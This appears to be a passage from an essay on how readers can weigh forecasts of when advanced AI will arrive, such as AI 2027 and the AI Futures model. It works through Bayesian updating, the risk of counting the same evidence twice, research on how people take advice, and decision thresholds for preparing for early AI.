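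A reader shouldn't set the probability that the calculations are correct too close to 1. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of statistical results were flawed, and audits of working spreadsheets that found error rates of about 88%. The program behind the April 2025 forecast had only about 300 lines, by titotal's count, and one mistake in it made one median date nine months too early. Lifland and colleagues said of their November 2026 update that they had wanted to publish it quickly and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

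A model can be adequate without being exactly right if it predicts what someone needs to know with enough precision. An error of nine months badly distorts the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 but hardly affects the probability of one by 2040, so a reader can trust the same model more for the later date. She can also trust it more for one milestone than another. If she accepts Tadepalli's objection that AI may need data from outside AI research before it can match experts in every field, she should give the AIFM less weight on TED-AI than on the Automated Coder.

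A second argument helps if it doesn't share the flaws of the first. If two models each have a 70% chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 49%. If the models share inputs, that chance is higher.

The weight w is a probability, so new evidence should change it. Suppose a reader gave the August 2026 version of the AIFM a weight of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the probability of the speed-up that the team inferred from METR's report in November was less than 4%. If the probability was 20% under the reader's other view, the odds fall fivefold and the weight drops to about 0.08. But if her other view was that AI would contribute little to research for decades, the probability under it might have been only 1%. The odds then rise fourfold, and the weight goes up to 0.63. A model that predicted badly can therefore still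 gain weight if the reader's alternative predicted worse. Both calculations assume that METR's estimate is right.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Todd found that most forecasters expected too little progress, which is a reason to trust alternatives that predict slow progress less. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google is a reason to trust models less if they treat METR's time horizon as a measure of real work.

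### Publication as an observation

A reader who can't judge a model's equations can still ask how likely its authors were to publish a short forecast in either case. Suppose the probability is 0.8 if AI of this kind is close and 0.5 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. If she starts with a 10% chance that such AI is close, or odds of 1 to 9, seeing the forecast raises her odds to 1.6 to 9, or about 15%.

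The 0.5 is the hard number to estimate, and the answer is very sensitive to it. Her probability rises to just under 11% if the authors would have published a short forecast 75% of the time even with AI decades away, and to 31% if they would have done so only 20% of the time.

One reason to set the number high is that the *AI 2027* team had formed its views on timelines and mostly finished writing before METR published its graph of time horizons. One author said the graph therefore played no part in their timelines. The story would probably still have been set in 2027 if the graph, the best public measurement of the trend, had looked quite different.

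A reason to set it lower is that the team has published forecasts that went against its earlier ones. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave much later dates than its old ones, and when Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again the following April, they reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions. Changes in the team's forecast are therefore more informative than the fact that it is short. Anyone who knew the team could have guessed that its dates would be early, but not that the December model would move them back by several years. A reader still has to set aside the part of a change that comes from fixing the model.

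If a short forecast is evidence that AI is close, a long one from the same people must be evidence that it isn't. With the original numbers, the team fails to publish a short forecast 20% of the time if AI is close and 50% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 0.4. That would lower the reader's probability from 10% to about 4%. She expected a short forecast with a probability of 53%, so her average probability afterwards is

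0.53 × 15.1% + 0.47 × 4.3% ≈ 10%

This is where she started, as it should be. If she were almost certain the team would publish a short forecast, seeing one could hardly change her mind.

The two methods can also be used to check each other. The move from 5% to 14% in the mixing example corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. A ratio of 1.6 would move her only to about 8%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.09. A reader who chooses both a weight of 0.3 and a ratio of 1.6 needs a reason for the difference. She might have one if she has studied the model and found its argument convincing, because the ratio of 1.6 reflects only the fact that these people published it. If she has read only the headline, she should move only to about 8%.

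### Counting the same evidence twice

She shouldn't both apply likelihood ratios and mix in the model's forecast. Suppose she starts at 10% and sees METR's chart, which she gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6, raising her probability to 15%. She then mixes in the model with a weight of 0.3 and gets 21%. Finally, she applies another ratio of 1.6 because skilled forecasters believe the result, and ends up at 30%. If she had only mixed in the model, she would have reached 17.5%.

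Each step sounds reasonable, but the model already contains METR's measurements and much of the forecasters' opinion. The reader has counted the data, the model and that opinion separately, and so has moved most of the way to the model's 35%, even though she thinks the model is probably unsound.

She can avoid this by treating the authors' all-things-considered forecast as a single piece of evidence. If she prefers to take the parts separately, she should count only what each one adds to those before it. Once she has counted METR's chart, the model adds an argument about what an Automated Coder requires and how much AI will speed up research. The authors' opinion then adds only what they know but left out of the model.

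### How the authors discount their own models

Readers can compare their weights with the adjustments Lifland made to forecasts from models he helped build. When the first model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, his own was 2030, mostly because he expected the model to have faults he hadn't found. In August 2026 he again chose a later date for the Automated Coder than the new model's, but the gap was smaller because the team had tested this model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model assumed.

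Brendan Halstead thought the AIFM's output was too confident. With his inputs, the model put the probability of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. The formula for mixing shows how small this discount is. He would get the same result by giving the model a weight of 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 to a view with probabilities of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

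0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Halstead also adjusted the time from an Automated Coder to TED-AI. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, so in most runs he capped this time at two, five or ten years. He gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months, in case there are unknown steps that nobody can speed up.

Such adjustments are easier to assess than a general allowance for unknown mistakes, which both men used to make their dates for the Automated Coder later. Ord and colleagues concede that doubt about an argument can move a probability either up or down. Such doubt should move the probability towards what the forecaster would believe without the argument, so his date should get later if his other evidence suggests slower progress than the model does, and earlier if it suggests faster. By November, the team thought its model had greatly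 underestimated AI's effect on research. If that is right, the allowances made in August moved the dates the wrong way.

A reader should discount a forecaster's all-things-considered forecast less than the model's raw output, because the forecaster has already allowed for some of the model's faults. But the reader still has to allow for mistakes that the whole team shares, which its members are badly placed to estimate. A weight of 0.8 on the forecast would be high for a reader who hasn't spent months checking the model.

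### How people weigh advice

Most people don't calculate how much weight to give someone else's estimate. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured the weight people give to advice in three studies and found that they discount it relative to their own opinion. *Seeking advice*, a later paper, calls this the most consistent finding in the field. It also notes that averaging one's own estimate with the advice is usually the most successful strategy, but that people combine the two only some of the time.

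A little statistics explains why averaging works. If two people's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the adviser a weight of

(own error variance) / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

If the reader's and the adviser's errors are independent, the weight on the adviser's forecast should be 0.5 when both are equally accurate, 0.8 when the adviser's errors are typically half as large as the reader's, and 0.2 when they are twice as large. On that assumption, a reader who thinks she is as good at forecasting AI as Lifland should move halfway to his view, and further if she thinks he is better.

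According to Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), people who discount advice lose even more accuracy when they have several advisers, because they give the advisers' combined opinions about the same weight whether there are two, four or eight. This habit may do less harm for AI timelines. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of eight opinions is only slightly more accurate than the average of two.

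One explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. A published model should help by setting out those reasons, though not much if the reader can't follow them. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends the discounting. It accepts that people in these experiments would do better if they took more advice, but points out that trusting others too much outside the laboratory can do serious harm. That risk applies to AI timelines too, since some people who publish forecasts also want to persuade readers to act.

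People can also give advice too much weight, at least for a while. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online discussion, said that his median for superintelligence was decades away after he had talked to certain sceptics, and less than ten years away after he had talked to Kokotajlo. He already knew both sets of arguments, so a fixed mixture of the two views would have served him better than whichever he had heard last. He also said that *AI 2027* had strengthened his belief in short timelines. His reason was that AI could be on course for superintelligence without improving steadily at everything, as long as it kept improving at the key skills. That argument doesn't depend on the date in the title, and if it was new to him, it was a good reason to change his mind.

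Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. But a forecaster who gives an unlikely event a higher probability than others do should lose much less reputation if it doesn't happen than he would gain if it did. Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% probability to a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 and another gave 5%. If none arrives, the result favours the cautious forecaster by only 95 to 70, a ratio of less than 1.4. If one arrives, it favours the bolder forecaster by 30 to 5, a ratio of 6. The philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless expects that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will treat the whole idea as discredited, because newspapers reported an illustrative story as a precise prediction.

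### Is a flawed model worth using?

In his reply to titotal in June 2025, Lifland called the *AI 2027* timelines forecast "(unfortunately) the world's state-of-the-art" and challenged others to do better. People who have to plan for AI need some distribution over dates, so rejecting the least bad model would leave them using a worse one.

Thane Ruthenis replied that being better than other forecasts doesn't make a forecast good. Both can be right, because knowing that a model is the best available doesn't tell a reader how much weight to give it. She can prefer Lifland's model to every other published model, give it a weight of 0.1, and give the other 0.9 to her own broader view rather than to a worse model.

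In a reply to titotal on the EA Forum, one writer defended acting on flawed forecasts. The writer admired the critique and, on trying the code, had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero, but argued that doing nothing is also a bet, usually that life will go on much as before. The writer thought that far more people do too little about AI than too much, and that those who changed their lives after reading *AI 2027* had mostly taken reasonable precautions, such as saving less for a few years or putting off having children. These precautions would do little lasting damage if AI took longer, the writer argued, whereas failing to prepare for its early arrival could be disastrous.

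This is a good argument for taking early AI seriously, but the model adds little to it. The writer's premise is that anyone who is extremely uncertain about AI should already give it a decent chance of arriving within their lifetime, which a reader can accept without seeing a simulation. The model is more useful when plans for early and late AI conflict. Someone who wants to influence AI policy might join the current government if she expects powerful AI in three years, but spend a decade building expertise if she expects it in 30. The writer thinks a compromise would often do badly in both cases, so even rough evidence about the date could determine which plan to choose.

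titotal would rather look for plans that survive extreme uncertainty. In physics, titotal argues, people expect a model to have a strong theoretical basis or to match existing data before they act on it, and this one had neither. The very wide ranges in *AI 2027* still understated the uncertainty, and another set of precise yearly forecasts would only make people more overconfident. titotal therefore advises against any action that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast is badly wrong.

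The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Saving a little less for a few years passes titotal's test because it is tolerable whether AI comes early or late, but spending all one's savings fails it. The real disagreement is about choices like the policy career, where there may be no plan that works well whenever AI arrives. Joining the government too early and waiting too long can both go badly wrong, so titotal's advice gives little help with that choice.

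### Planning for a wide range of dates

In 2026 Toby Ord argued that people should give substantial probability to a wide range of dates instead of debating whether timelines are short or long. Smart, informed people have disagreed about this for years. Anyone who holds a narrow range must be nearly certain that she sees the matter more clearly than equally capable people do, and that can be true only about half the time. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three to 100 years.

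He also pointed out that even forecasters known for short timelines have broad distributions. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts implied a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% after that. It would be a mistake to plan only for the next term because it was the most likely.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival without giving up on slower projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the same reasoning, if a model raises a reader's probability that AI will arrive before her project has an effect from 5% to 14%, the project's expected value falls from 95% to 86% of what it would be without that risk.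 If the project was twice as valuable as her next best option before the change, it is still the best option.

A commenter on Ord's essay agreed that the range of possible dates is wide but thought that most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on early ones. The commenter argued that each person's work matters more if AI comes early, because fewer people have time to prepare, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Work aimed at short timelines also usually remains useful if AI takes longer, the commenter thought, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. How much effort to devote to a date therefore depends on more than its probability, and a reader can accept Ord's wide range while still working mainly on early dates.

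### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. A similar case applies to forecasts of dates. Officials can check a flood forecast against centuries of floods, but they have no past cases for checking a forecast of the first Automated Coder. A government that restricts companies or citizens should also be able to give them reasons they can examine, and a model's probability of 35% is a poor reason if it rests on guessed inputs.

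*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the complaint that AI risk lacks objective probabilities. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers warned against launching it. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert opinion, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is itself a choice.

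Governments that wait for better numbers are also assuming something about the risk, so unreliable numbers alone don't justify waiting. But it would be a bad idea to pass a law that takes effect once the probability of an Automated Coder within two years reaches 10%, because equally competent modellers could put the figure at 3% or 30%. It would be more reasonable to adopt measures that are worthwhile anywhere in that range, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI is doing.

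Lifland and colleagues want much more than that. They think that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is urgent to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This would mean giving up a lot if they are wrong, so the case for it depends more heavily on their probabilities and on what they think would happen without a pause.

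### When a modest probability is enough

Someone can have good reason to prepare for an event she doesn't expect. Let p be the probability that AI arrives early, B the benefit of having prepared if it does, and C the cost of having prepared if it doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C / (B + C)

The table applies this rule to the reader whose probability for 2027 rose from 5% to 14%.

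| Preparation | Benefit if AI is early, for each unit of cost if it isn't | Probability needed | At 5% | At 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap precaution | 50 | 2% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Costly precaution | 9 | 10% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Drastic change | 1 | 50% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The model changes only the decision about the costly precaution. The reader should have taken the cheap one anyway, and she still shouldn't make the drastic change. So it makes sense to check whether any plausible weight would alter the decision before arguing about the right weight. The costly precaution is worthwhile if w is above one sixth, so she doesn't have to choose between 0.3 and 0.5.

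Toby Ord compares the situation to a mayor hearing that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should prepare, although the volcano probably won't erupt. A quiet year wouldn't show that preparing was a mistake, and the decision to prepare isn't evidence that an eruption is coming. Similarly, people can take *AI 2027* seriously enough to act without believing its date, and their actions give others no extra reason to believe it.

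It also helps to separate where AI is heading from how fast it is going. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that each of the main claims about imminent superintelligence combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A reader may become much more confident that AI will automate AI research while hardly changing her mind about the year. Her added confidence could justify preparations that are useful whenever that automation happens.

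The rule for deciding when to prepare is vulnerable to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a claim of large enough stakes makes even a tiny probability seem to justify almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. So is 14%, but a reader who gave the model a weight of 0.001 could still talk herself into drastic action by imagining a large enough catastrophe. She can guard against this by choosing the weight before she considers the stakes, and by asking whether she would accept the same reasoning from someone about a different catastrophe.
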